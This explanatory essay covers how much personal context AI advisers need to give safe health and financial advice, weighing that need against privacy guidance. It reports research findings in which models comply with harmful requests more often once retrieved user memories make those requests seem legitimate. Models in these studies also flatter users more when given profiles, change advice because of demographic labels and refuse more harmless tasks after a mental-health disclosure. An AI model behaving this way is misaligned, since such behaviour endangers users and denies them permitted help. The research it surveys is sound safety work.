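# Data minimization and the personal context an AI needs to give safe advice

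## Why safe advice needs private facts, and why people are told to withhold them

Many people now ask AI chatbots for advice about their health, money and personal troubles. Good advice on these matters depends on facts about the person asking, often ones they would rather keep private, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a debt or a pregnancy. Data minimization, a central principle of privacy law, limits the personal data an organization may collect to what it needs for a stated purpose. Consumer agencies tell the public more bluntly not to share sensitive information with chatbots. Anyone who builds or evaluates an AI adviser needs to know how its advice changes when people withhold that information.

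A person asks a chatbot what to take for a headache, and it suggests ibuprofen at the dose on the packet. This is sound advice for most healthy adults, but this person takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat and did not think to mention it. Warfarin slows clotting. Ibuprofen makes platelets (the cells that plug a damaged blood vessel) less sticky and can damage the stomach lining. Someone who takes both is more likely to bleed, often in the stomach or gut, and the bleeding is harder to stop. A pharmacist who knew about the warfarin would usually suggest acetaminophen instead and warn against heavy regular use, which can strengthen warfarin's effect. Knowing about the warfarin would also change the advice on when to seek help. After a mild knock to the head, most healthy adults with a slight headache can wait and watch, but a person on a blood thinner should get checked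 promptly because of the risk of bleeding inside the skull.

Both readers get the same accurate reply, but whether it is safe depends on who reads it. The facts about a person that affect whether advice would harm them make up the safety-relevant context of a question.

Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University, studies this sort of failure, in which answers are technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context, according to Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*. Her team collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, containing about 25,000 user messages across 21 medical specialties, and found that patients' questions are very different from the exam questions developers usually use to test models. For example, people ask what dose of a drug to take for a condition they may not have. Spivey gives no rate of harm, so the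 findings show how people ask and are only indirect evidence of how often the answers hurt them.

### Data minimization and contextual integrity

The best-known wording of data minimization is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Each of these three requirements matters in a different way in the headache case.

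- *Adequate* means enough for the purpose. If the purpose is to tell this person which painkiller to take, the adviser needs to know about blood thinners, and probably about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and pregnancy too.
- *Relevant* means connected to the purpose. The person's employer has no bearing on the choice of painkiller.
- *Limited* means no more than the purpose requires. "I take warfarin" is enough, and the cardiologist's letter, with its name, address and date of birth, is too much.

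Data minimization requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary, though people who use the phrase loosely tend to remember only the limit. An adviser that recommends ibuprofen to everyone without asking any questions has too little data to be adequate, and the remedy is to collect more. How much it needs depends on how the company states its purpose. A general leaflet about headaches requires no facts about the reader, so a company that sells personal advice but collects only what a leaflet would require is minimizing data for the wrong purpose.

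Data minimization concerns how much information an organization holds, while contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, concerns where information goes. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells a cardiologist about a bleeding problem, the cardiologist can properly tell the pharmacist who fills the warfarin prescription. Telling the patient's employer would be a violation, even though the information is no more intimate.

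A chatbot is a new kind of recipient for private information, and the norms for sharing with it are unsettled. Lloyd Minor, the dean of Stanford's medical school, told the Associated Press that uploading a medical chart to a language model is "very different than handing it to a new doctor", referring to privacy standards (Perrone, 2026, *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*). The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds the doctor but generally not the chatbot company. So a person can be willing to tell a pharmacist that they take warfarin and reasonably hesitate to tell a chatbot.

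### What officials and clinicians tell the public

On November 9, 2026, New York's Division of Consumer Protection told people not to share Social Security numbers, names, addresses, birth dates, financial account numbers, passwords, legal documents, medical diagnoses or laboratory results with chatbots, according to *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com. The state's acting chief information officer, Jenson Jacob, went further and advised against sharing any health information. They warned of identity theft and financial harm, and the division's alert noted that some companies keep conversations or train models on them.

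The Ohio Attorney General advises people not to give a chatbot their names, addresses, account numbers or Social Security numbers, or anything else they would not share with a stranger. In News4JAX's *Should you trust AI to answer your health questions* (2026), Consumer Reports advises people to keep sensitive health information private and to use AI as a starting point rather than for diagnosis or treatment. In *Never Use ChatGPT For These Five Tasks*, James (2026) warns readers of the technology site Engadget against trusting ChatGPT with sensitive information.

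Some clinicians complain that patients tell chatbots too little. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, a hospital physician and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist, describes patients who arrived with a different diagnosis from an AI tool. Dale looked at what they had typed and found that they had left out their full list of medications. In AARP's *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice*, Marc Succi, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, says a chatbot may assume that a person has no other medical problems and takes nothing that would interact with what it recommends. Perrone reports that Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, advises giving the chatbot as many details as possible.

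Some experimental evidence supports the clinicians. Perrone describes an Oxford University study with about 1,300 participants, some of whom used chatbots to research hypothetical health conditions. The chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when they were given the full written scenario, but people who used a chatbot made no better decisions than people who used online searches or their own judgment. Adam Mahdi, the lead author, attributed the failure to the interaction, because people often left out necessary information and also had trouble telling the good parts of a reply from the bad. Omitted facts therefore explain only part of the gap. Mahdi's team ran the study in 2024, on models that are now well out of date. A newer model may be better at prompting users for missing information, but it still cannot take into account a prescription that nobody has mentioned.

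Several sources tell people both to share private facts and to withhold them. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Guidance and best practices for using AI* (2026) tells readers, in a single bullet point, to state their age, sex and preexisting conditions to get more useful suggestions, and then to avoid sharing sensitive information. AARP, the US organization for older people, tells its members to give enough context but protect their privacy. Dale wants the full context in the prompt but also wants patients to think twice before sharing their records. This advice isn't foolish, but it doesn't tell a person on warfarin whether to mention the drug.

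Much of the conflict comes from treating two kinds of fact alike. Most of New York's list consists of identifiers and credentials, which a thief can use, but almost none of them help determine which painkiller is safe. The list also includes diagnoses and laboratory results. The irregular heartbeat, for example, would alert a careful adviser to the blood thinner, but it is of little use to someone opening a credit card in another person's name. It could do other harm, for instance with an insurer or an employer, but that is not the harm officials cited. A person can mention the warfarin and still follow Ohio's specific list, but not Jacob's advice.

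A few advisers come close to distinguishing identity from context. *What You Should Know Before Using AI Chatbots or Health Apps*, on a Lyme disease patient site, advises asking questions "without context" and gives the example of a 35-year-old female and her symptoms. Her age, sex and symptoms are context, but the example leaves out her identity. Naheed Ali, a Miami physician whom Tanatarova (2026) interviewed for Newsweek in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, warns against pasting in results with one's name attached. Tanatarova's closing list of tips leaves out the qualification about names and tells readers not to upload any sensitive test results.

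*Oversharing* is giving an adviser facts the answer doesn't need. *Withholding* is keeping back facts it does need, whether on purpose or because the person never realized they mattered. Consumer agencies mostly warn about oversharing and clinicians about withholding, but reducing one does not necessarily increase the other. A single message can also contain both. Suppose the person with the headache uploads a complete medical file from two years ago, with name, address and insurance number, but was prescribed warfarin last month. The company now holds a lot of sensitive data, and the reply is still dangerous because the file doesn't mention the warfarin.

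### How many people ask, and how many worry

Three national surveys from 2026 show the scale in the United States. The health policy organization KFF published polls in March (KFF, 2026) and June (KFF, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey in August.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | What counts as use | Share of US adults |
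|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, March poll | February 24 to March 2 | 1,343 | Sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, June poll | May 7 to 31 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 22 to 28 | 3,488 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The questions differ, so the small gaps between the rows mean little. The trend is clearer, since KFF's monthly figure was 17% in June 2024. In the March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. For the rest, no clinician had a later chance to notice a prescription they hadn't mentioned to the chatbot.

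In the March poll, 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about its privacy. So roughly one American adult in twelve (0.13 × 0.65 ≈ 8%) has given medical information to an AI tool and is concerned about its privacy.

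People's comfort with sharing personal health information with a chatbot varies by the group surveyed. In a Pew survey of people who already use chatbots for health, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing it, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. In AARP's survey of older adults, 69% said they were not comfortable sharing it. Age probably explains part of the difference, but Pew's sample also left out anyone whose worries had kept them from using chatbots for health. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that about half of adults expect AI in medicine to worsen the security of patients' information.

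Some people go to a chatbot precisely because it feels private. In KFF's March poll, 36% of those who had used AI for health gave as a major reason that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that 35% of chatbot users turn to one for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. These people want privacy from a doctor's reaction, or perhaps a relative's, while New York's officials have in mind privacy from a company's servers. Contextual integrity makes sense of this, since the two worries concern different recipients. (Why people withhold facts from doctors and from machines is a research question in its own right.)

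### Products that ask for the records, and who decides

While officials tell people to keep medical records out of chatbots, technology companies have begun to ask for them. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, wellness apps and wearable devices. Anthropic offers similar features to some users of its chatbot, Claude. Perrone reports that both companies keep health information separate from other data, do not train models on it, and let users opt in and disconnect at any time. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, also lists Microsoft's Copilot Health and a health AI service from Amazon. A connected record could settle the headache case without any effort from the user, provided the record includes the prescription and the software checks for it. But it also gives the company access to the whole file when the question required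 only one line of it.

The person with the headache controls what to type and whether to connect a record, and public guidance is written almost entirely for that person. Relying on the user in this way is awkward, because to mention the warfarin they must already know that blood thinners affect the choice of painkiller, and someone who knew that might not have needed to ask.

The company that deploys the adviser decides whether to ask users about their other medicines before the software names a drug, what data to store, and what the software recommends when a user declines to answer. The model provider's training affects how readily the model detects missing information, and the provider may also set the terms on which it keeps conversations. OpenAI is both deployer and provider for ChatGPT Health, whereas a pharmacy chain that built an adviser on a rented model would be only the deployer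 and would have less control over what the provider does with the data. Wachter, who broadly favors these tools, names follow-up questions as one area where they could improve.

Regulators decide what a company may collect, what it must find out before it advises, and who is liable when bad advice causes harm. Liability is already in dispute. Tanatarova reports that in October 2026 the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had given dangerous advice. A draft bill in Utah would establish who can be liable when medical AI errs, which could include developers, doctors and healthcare organizations. Companies have a reason to ask about the warfarin if they expect to pay for bad advice, but a reason not to keep the answer if they expect to pay for a data breach.

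## How personal context changes the safety of advice

A company deciding whether its adviser should ask about other medicines needs to know how much safer the answers would make its advice. Researchers have measured this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some give the user's profile only to the judge who rates the reply, which shows how much danger a rating for a generic user misses. Others give the profile to the model and check whether its replies improve. Only the second method can show whether disclosing the facts helps the user, because a reply can look far worse to a judge who knows the user takes warfarin even if the model would have written the same reply with that information.

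### Rating the same reply for different people

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues put 48 questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no information about the person asking. Separately, people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and few people to turn to.

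OpenAI's o3 model rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. It rated each reply twice, once for a generic user (context-blind evaluation) and once when given a client's profile (context-aware evaluation).

The replies scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability. For clients of medium vulnerability, the health replies' scores dropped to about 4, while the financial replies' scores barely changed. For highly vulnerable clients, scores fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with all three models and in both domains. The judge read the same replies each time, so the whole drop came from the client's circumstances.

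No clinician or financial adviser checked o3's ratings, and Kempermann and colleagues recommend expert validation before anyone makes firm claims about a particular model. After reading about someone's debts, illness and isolation, o3 might mark down almost any reply, including some that a human professional would accept. The direction of the effect is plausible because it matches cases like the headache, where the danger is undisputed, but its size is much less certain.

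In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same rubric to real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier conversation. A different AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated those conversations twice, once without the user's background and once with a profile the researchers compiled from the earlier chats.

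In the Indian data, the judge rated about 29 out of 100 conversations as high-risk (a score of 3 or lower) when it had no information about the user. With the user's profile, it moved about 18 of the other 71 into the high-risk group and about 3 of the original 29 out of it, for a total of 44. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in the other three countries. In every country, about one in four conversations that the judge had rated low-risk became high-risk once it had the user's profile.

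The high-risk share rose most in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. The share rose much less for questions about symptoms, which had looked risky from the start. An adviser that asks about the user's health only when a question sounds medical would therefore miss many of the people it could hurt.

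These results have weaknesses. The participants were crowdworkers, and those who had revealed something about their health were already having riskier conversations. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the context-blind judge had flagged and found a concrete fault in each, but did not check the ratings that changed when the judge was given a profile. The researchers also measured risk, not what happened to anyone afterwards.

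The share of these conversations that the context-blind judge rated high-risk rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, did better in India and Nigeria, though on few conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cannot say why the rate rose. Newer models may refuse less often, and people may have changed how they use them.

### Giving the facts to the model

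The largest test of whether models do better with a profile is PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios from Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The scenarios, some from Reddit posts and some synthetic, cover seven domains: life, education, relationships, health, social matters, finance and careers. In one of them, a person asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. The profile adds that the person is 23 and anxious. Each profile has ten attributes:

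- age, gender, marital status, profession, education and economic situation
- physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion

Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered each question with and without the profile. With the profile, their average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, a gain of 43%. The gain was similar across domains, ranging from 37.5% to 45.6%.

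This is good evidence that models of that generation could use personal facts to write better replies. It is weaker evidence that the replies became less dangerous, because the score combines sensitivity to risk with emotional empathy and fit with the user. A model told that someone is 23 and anxious can easily sound more empathetic and tailored. If the three parts count equally, an average gain of 1.2 points could consist of 1.6 points each for empathy and fit and only 0.4 for risk. The models are also old, and a newer one might do better without the profile or use it better.

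Wu and colleagues found that some of the ten attributes helped more than others. When a model was limited to a few of them, its score depended heavily on which ones, so they built RAISE, a method for choosing what to ask. The attributes are also coarse. The health field, for example, holds values such as "chronic illness" or "good", so it would record the person with the headache as chronically ill but leave out the blood thinner.

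In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues made the questions closer to what people actually type by adding one, three or five facts about the client in natural language. The three models then answered again. With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to nearly 4, which recovered about half of the two-point drop. The scores for other clients changed little.

They also tested whether it matters which facts come first. For each topic, 10 professionals ranked 14 kinds of personal information by how much they matter for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The researchers expected the professionals' order to produce safer replies, but they found no significant difference. The two groups' top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance, so the prompts being compared contained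 mostly the same facts.

The overlap is encouraging because it suggests that users and professionals agree on what matters. But it doesn't show that users would volunteer these facts, since someone can rank income first and still leave it out of a message. People often include much less context in what they type, as Jordan Dale's patients and the participants in the Oxford study did.

Finance provides some related evidence. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. The advice was mostly sensible, but it relied on rules of thumb and called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even when people had enough savings to avoid them. A structured prompt with full details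 of the person's finances produced steadier spending. That prompt also included instructions to plan over the whole life cycle and act in the user's best interest, so the steadier spending can't be attributed to the added facts alone.

### Having a fact and using it

In *Safe for Whom?*, five facts recovered only half of the drop. Some of the decisive facts may have been among the nine left out, and the judge may have been harsh on any reply to a vulnerable person. The models may also have had the facts they needed and not used them, and there is direct evidence that this happens.

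In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) built U-SafeBench, a benchmark of 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but dangerous from someone with the matching user profile. They wrote 157 profiles, consisting mainly of medical conditions and criminal records. For example, a pregnant user asks a shopping agent to buy beer, or a user with depression asks how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous. The model received the profile with the request, and the researchers counted a refusal as the safe response.

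The 18 models tested refused only 18.6% of these requests on average. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. On average, the models refused 43% of requests that might help someone commit a crime, but only 10% of those that endangered the user's physical health. Developers had trained these models to avoid helping criminals, but apparently had trained them much less to protect users with particular health risks, such as people who shouldn't drink.

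The researchers then had each model write down what it should avoid saying to the particular user before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals rose to 83.5%, and it also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. It evidently already had the knowledge to recognize many of the dangers it had missed. Some other models improved substantially, but several gained nothing or got worse, and the average over 15 models rose only from 21% to 28%.

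All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages no longer describe the models people use. Refusal is also a poor measure of good advice. A model that refused to discuss painkillers with someone on warfarin would score as safe, though a pharmacist would do better by suggesting acetaminophen. In U-SafeBench, refusal is the correct response when a person with an arson record asks how to start a fire quickly, even if that person is going camping. People who expect to be refused like this have a good reason not to disclose their records.

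The same gap between having a fact and using it appears in real conversations. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already mentioned the ulcer, the surgery or the suicidal thoughts, sometimes in the same conversation. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the person but added no warning or referral. Where the user had mentioned the fact weeks earlier, ChatGPT may no longer have had access to it, so some of these omissions were probably failures of memory.

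Finding the relevant facts is hard when an adviser has a lot of data. In *PACE*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) gave each synthetic user about 2,000 stored facts. On average, four of these determined whether a given request was a good idea. In one case, a user asks for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend who, according to a stored fact, is allergic to shellfish. Standard search methods struggled to find the decisive facts, which often have little in common with the wording of the request.

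Someone who connects an entire medical record and asks "What can I take for a headache?" can't be sure that the model will receive a note about their irregular heartbeat and warfarin prescription, because a search based on the question may miss a note that has no words in common with it. Typing "I take warfarin" along with the question ensures that the model receives that information.

### Memories that make harmful requests look acceptable

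More context can also make a model less careful, which is worse than the model ignoring it. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* with a benchmark called PS-Bench. They invented ten users with long histories of harmless chats about work, hobbies and plans, and gave five models access to these chats through five different memory systems. They then sent harmful requests, such as ones about self-harm, abuse or financial crime, with and without three retrieved memories.

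The models complied more often when they had the memories in all 25 combinations. The relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%. The smallest was for GPT-4o mini, whose rate of harmful replies rose from 23.1% to 26.8%, less than 4 points. The largest was for DeepSeek V3.2, whose rate rose from 9.0% to 30.9%.

The researchers call the cause intent legitimation. The memories suggest an innocent reason for the request, and the model responds as if that reason were the real one. For instance, a model with memories of a user's hiking trips may treat a malicious question about fire as a question about campfires. The researchers found signs of this inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Adding memories shifted its internal representations of harmful requests away from those of other malicious requests and toward those of harmless ones.

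When the researchers added chats on a single theme, such as illness, money trouble or depression, compliance rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme. This is a concern for an adviser on personal crises, whose users discuss the things that could make a dangerous request seem understandable. Harmful replies to self-harm requests also increased with ordinary memories and no added theme, from 5% without memory to between 11% and 17% with it for GPT-4o, and from 1% to between 20% and 40% for DeepSeek V3.2.

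A simple remedy was to identify, before the model answered, any memories that might make the request seem justified, and to add a short reminder not to use them that way. With GPT-4o mini, this cut harmful replies by about 27% on average across three memory systems, and two of them then produced harmful replies less often than a model with no memory. Those two still recalled facts about the user about as well as before, while the third became noticeably worse at it. Since the reminder left the memories in place, much of the danger seems to come from how the model uses them.

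The PS-Bench results give reason to doubt that a longer history always makes an adviser safer. But PS-Bench measures what happens when someone asks for something harmful, and the person with the headache isn't doing that, so the results aren't a reason to avoid telling an adviser about a prescription.

### What a mental health disclosure changes

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. The study used harmful and harmless versions of 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools. Some prompts had no information about the user. Others began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. A third set added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the same biography.

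Most models completed somewhat less of the harmful work when they had the biography, and usually a little less again with the disclosure. Gemini 3 Flash's score on harmful tasks fell from 51.8% to 46.9% and then to 45.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 13.7% to 11.3% and then to 9.7%. But several models also refused more of the harmless tasks. The three Claude models refused them at these rates:

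| Model | No biography | Ordinary biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain in safety looks too small to justify the loss of help with harmless tasks. Its score on harmful tasks was already low and fell by about one point, from 5.5% to 4.4%, while its refusals of harmless tasks rose by 18 points. The ordinary biography accounts for 10 of those points, and the disclosure of a mental health condition accounts for the other 8.

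These numbers probably overstate how often it would happen in everyday use, because the harmless tasks are counterparts of harmful ones. The disclosure sentence alone had a modest effect, which was often not statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for multiple comparisons. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic health condition did not consistently have the same effect. Some models may therefore treat mental health as a special warning sign, though Yildirim leaves open whether the reason is stigma, a safety filter that reacts to keywords, or something else.

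Personal context made models more compliant in PS-Bench and less compliant here. One plausible explanation is that PS-Bench retrieved memories of particular events, which can provide a reason for a request, whereas a job title and a taste for films don't explain why someone wants help with a crime. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also differ in their models and tasks.

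### Details that change advice without good reason

Some personal details change an AI's advice even though they are irrelevant to it. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, analyzed more than 1.7 million model outputs about medical cases. They kept the clinical facts the same and varied the patient's social and demographic description in 32 ways. The description alone changed how urgently the models said the patient needed care, which tests they recommended and whether they referred the patient.

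More recent models still have this problem. In a similar experiment described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers added demographic prefixes to clinical questions and compared the answers with the originals. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). OpenBioLLM, a medical model, was the least stable, and several prefixes each changed more than 60% of its answers. MedGemma changed the fewest answers on average, but of the 68 changes whose direction the researchers could classify, 47 were toward more aggressive care. A patient who gets more aggressive care because of a demographic label may undergo unnecessary tests or treatment, though such care isn't always worse. The prefixes were deliberately artificial, so the 20.3% measures instability and doesn't estimate how often real patients get different advice.

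In finance, Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of a demographic label from the effect of what people write. GPT-5.2 recommended that men put a larger share of their money in stocks than women. To find out why, the researchers randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap remained when men's and women's prompts carried the same label, so that part came from differences in what they had written. The other third came from the label itself, which contains no information about a person's income, savings or ability to bear a loss. Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

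Most people will never notice any harm from the gender label, but small differences in advice add up over a working life. In the simulations, wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with prompts written by men than with prompts written by women, mostly because of how they had asked. Users can avoid the part of this gap that comes from the label by leaving it out, at least if the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal their gender.

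### Personal context and flattery

An adviser that knows its user may also become too eager to agree. Suppose the person with the headache mentions taking warfarin but adds that ibuprofen has never caused trouble before. The adviser now has the fact that matters most, but it has to contradict the user to give safe advice.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which, according to the Reddit users who first discussed them, the person asking had behaved badly. They counted a reply as flattery if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

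Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro flattered the user in 30% of its replies, Claude Sonnet 4 in 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini in 73%. A memory profile distilled from the student's conversations raised these rates by about 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. The raw conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points, even though they contained everything in the profile. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the facts. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either the profile or the raw conversations.

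In October 2026, a team at Meta published a larger test that still found the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction, so models weren't penalized for agreeing with something true. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a persona also raised it, even when that persona was different from the one asking the question. Long, impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly, so prompt length doesn't explain the effect.

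An assistant with memory can also flatter users in a new way, by going along with references to things that are not in its memory. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, includes tests for this. If someone says "you remember that my doctor cleared me for ibuprofen" and no such conversation took place, an assistant eager to please might confirm it and give a dose.

### Which facts helped, and for whom

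The case for disclosure is strongest for facts that rule out some advice, such as a drug, an illness, a recent operation or a lack of savings. In the context-aware ratings, these facts made ordinary replies dangerous, and a model that knows them can change its recommendation. The evidence that models do so reliably is weaker, because PENGUIN's gains combine safety with empathy and the one-point gain for highly vulnerable clients depends on a single AI judge.

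People with several problems at once stand to gain the most from sharing personal context. Age also matters, but probably because older people have more to disclose. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, conversations with users aged 36 or over were about one and a half times as likely as those with users aged 18 to 25 to be re-rated as high-risk once the judge had the user's profile. For clients of low vulnerability, extra facts made almost no difference to safety, so disclosing them would have reduced their privacy for little benefit. But an adviser can't identify these clients before it has asked any questions.

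Mental health is the hardest case because personal context can help an adviser respond to a risk but can also weaken its caution. An adviser that doesn't know about someone's suicidal thoughts can't respond to them, and when the user's profile was considered, conversations about emotional wellbeing showed the second-largest increase in how risky they looked, after fitness. But when the PS-Bench researchers rewrote harmful requests to fit the lives of ten users, memory weakened the model's caution most for Deborah, who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for support. Telling an adviser about a crisis seems worthwhile when the question depends on it, but a developer shouldn't assume that this will make the model more careful.

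The case for including gender or race labels is much weaker. Some medical answers depend on sex or pregnancy, and then the adviser needs to know. But none of the experiments with labels showed a benefit from including them routinely, and several showed advice changing for no good reason.

How the facts reach the model may matter as much as which facts it receives. The flattery results favor stating a fact in the question over giving the model a standing profile and an instruction to personalize. The U-SafeBench remedy suggests having the model work out what the fact rules out before it answers. A useful next experiment would give a current model either the single line about warfarin or the person's entire profile, then have pharmacists rate both sets of replies for danger and undue agreement.

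## Choosing which facts a question needs

An adviser needs a fact only if its value could change the advice. This test serves both safety and privacy. Going without a fact that could change the advice puts the person at risk, while asking for one that couldn't exposes them for no benefit. (Data protection law has its own tests of necessity, which may give different results.)

To apply the test, the adviser considers each possible value of a missing fact and checks whether its recommendation would stay the same. It needs to know whether the person with the headache takes blood thinners, because they would rule out ibuprofen. If the person takes warfarin, the adviser doesn't need to know why, since the advice to avoid ibuprofen is the same whether the warfarin is for an irregular heartbeat or a clot in the leg. The person can therefore keep the diagnosis private.

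### Determinable questions

A question is determinable if its right answer stays the same whatever the missing facts are. Medical scoring systems allow an exact definition because they convert facts into points and compare the total with a threshold, T. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *When to Stop Asking*. The lowest possible score, L, counts every missing item at its minimum points, and the highest, H, counts each at its maximum.

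- If L ≥ T or H < T, both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, and the question is determinable.
- If L < T ≤ H, the missing facts could still change the answer.

One example is CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common kind of irregular heartbeat. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
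| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Previous stroke or transient ischemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 2 |

CHADS2 serves here only to illustrate the test. It isn't treatment advice, and European guidelines now use a newer score.

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points. The other answers could raise the total to 6 but can't bring it below 2, so the question can already be answered. An adviser that then asked about diabetes or strokes would collect sensitive information that this question doesn't need, though a different question might.

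Another person has hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes, and the adviser doesn't know their age or stroke history. Their lowest possible score is 1, for hypertension alone, and their highest is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The threshold lies between these scores, so the adviser has to ask for more information, even though this person has already disclosed three facts and the 80-year-old only two.

### Which question to ask next

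A yes to either remaining question would settle the matter, since being 75 or older would bring the total to at least 2 and a previous stroke would bring it to at least 3. A no to either would leave it open, so the adviser should start with the question more likely to get a yes and ask the other only if the answer is no.

*Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* (Lam, Romiti and colleagues, 2025) analyzed an international registry of 21,260 patients with atrial fibrillation. About 14% had had a stroke or transient ischemic attack. Their mean age was 70 (standard deviation 10), so roughly a third were probably 75 or older. At these rates, an adviser that asks about age first needs about 1.7 questions on average, compared with about 1.9 if it asks about strokes first. Asking about age first also means that roughly a third of people would never have to reveal their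 stroke history. The rates could differ among people with hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes. However, age is also the less sensitive question for most people, so asking it first seems right on both counts.

CHADS2 uses age only to check whether someone is 75 or older, so the adviser can ask just that. A date of birth would add nothing to the score, and an identity thief could use it. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that automates this kind of substitution, removing some of a model's inputs or making them coarser with little or no loss of accuracy. If the adviser stores the answer, though, a 74-year-old's "no" will soon be out of date.

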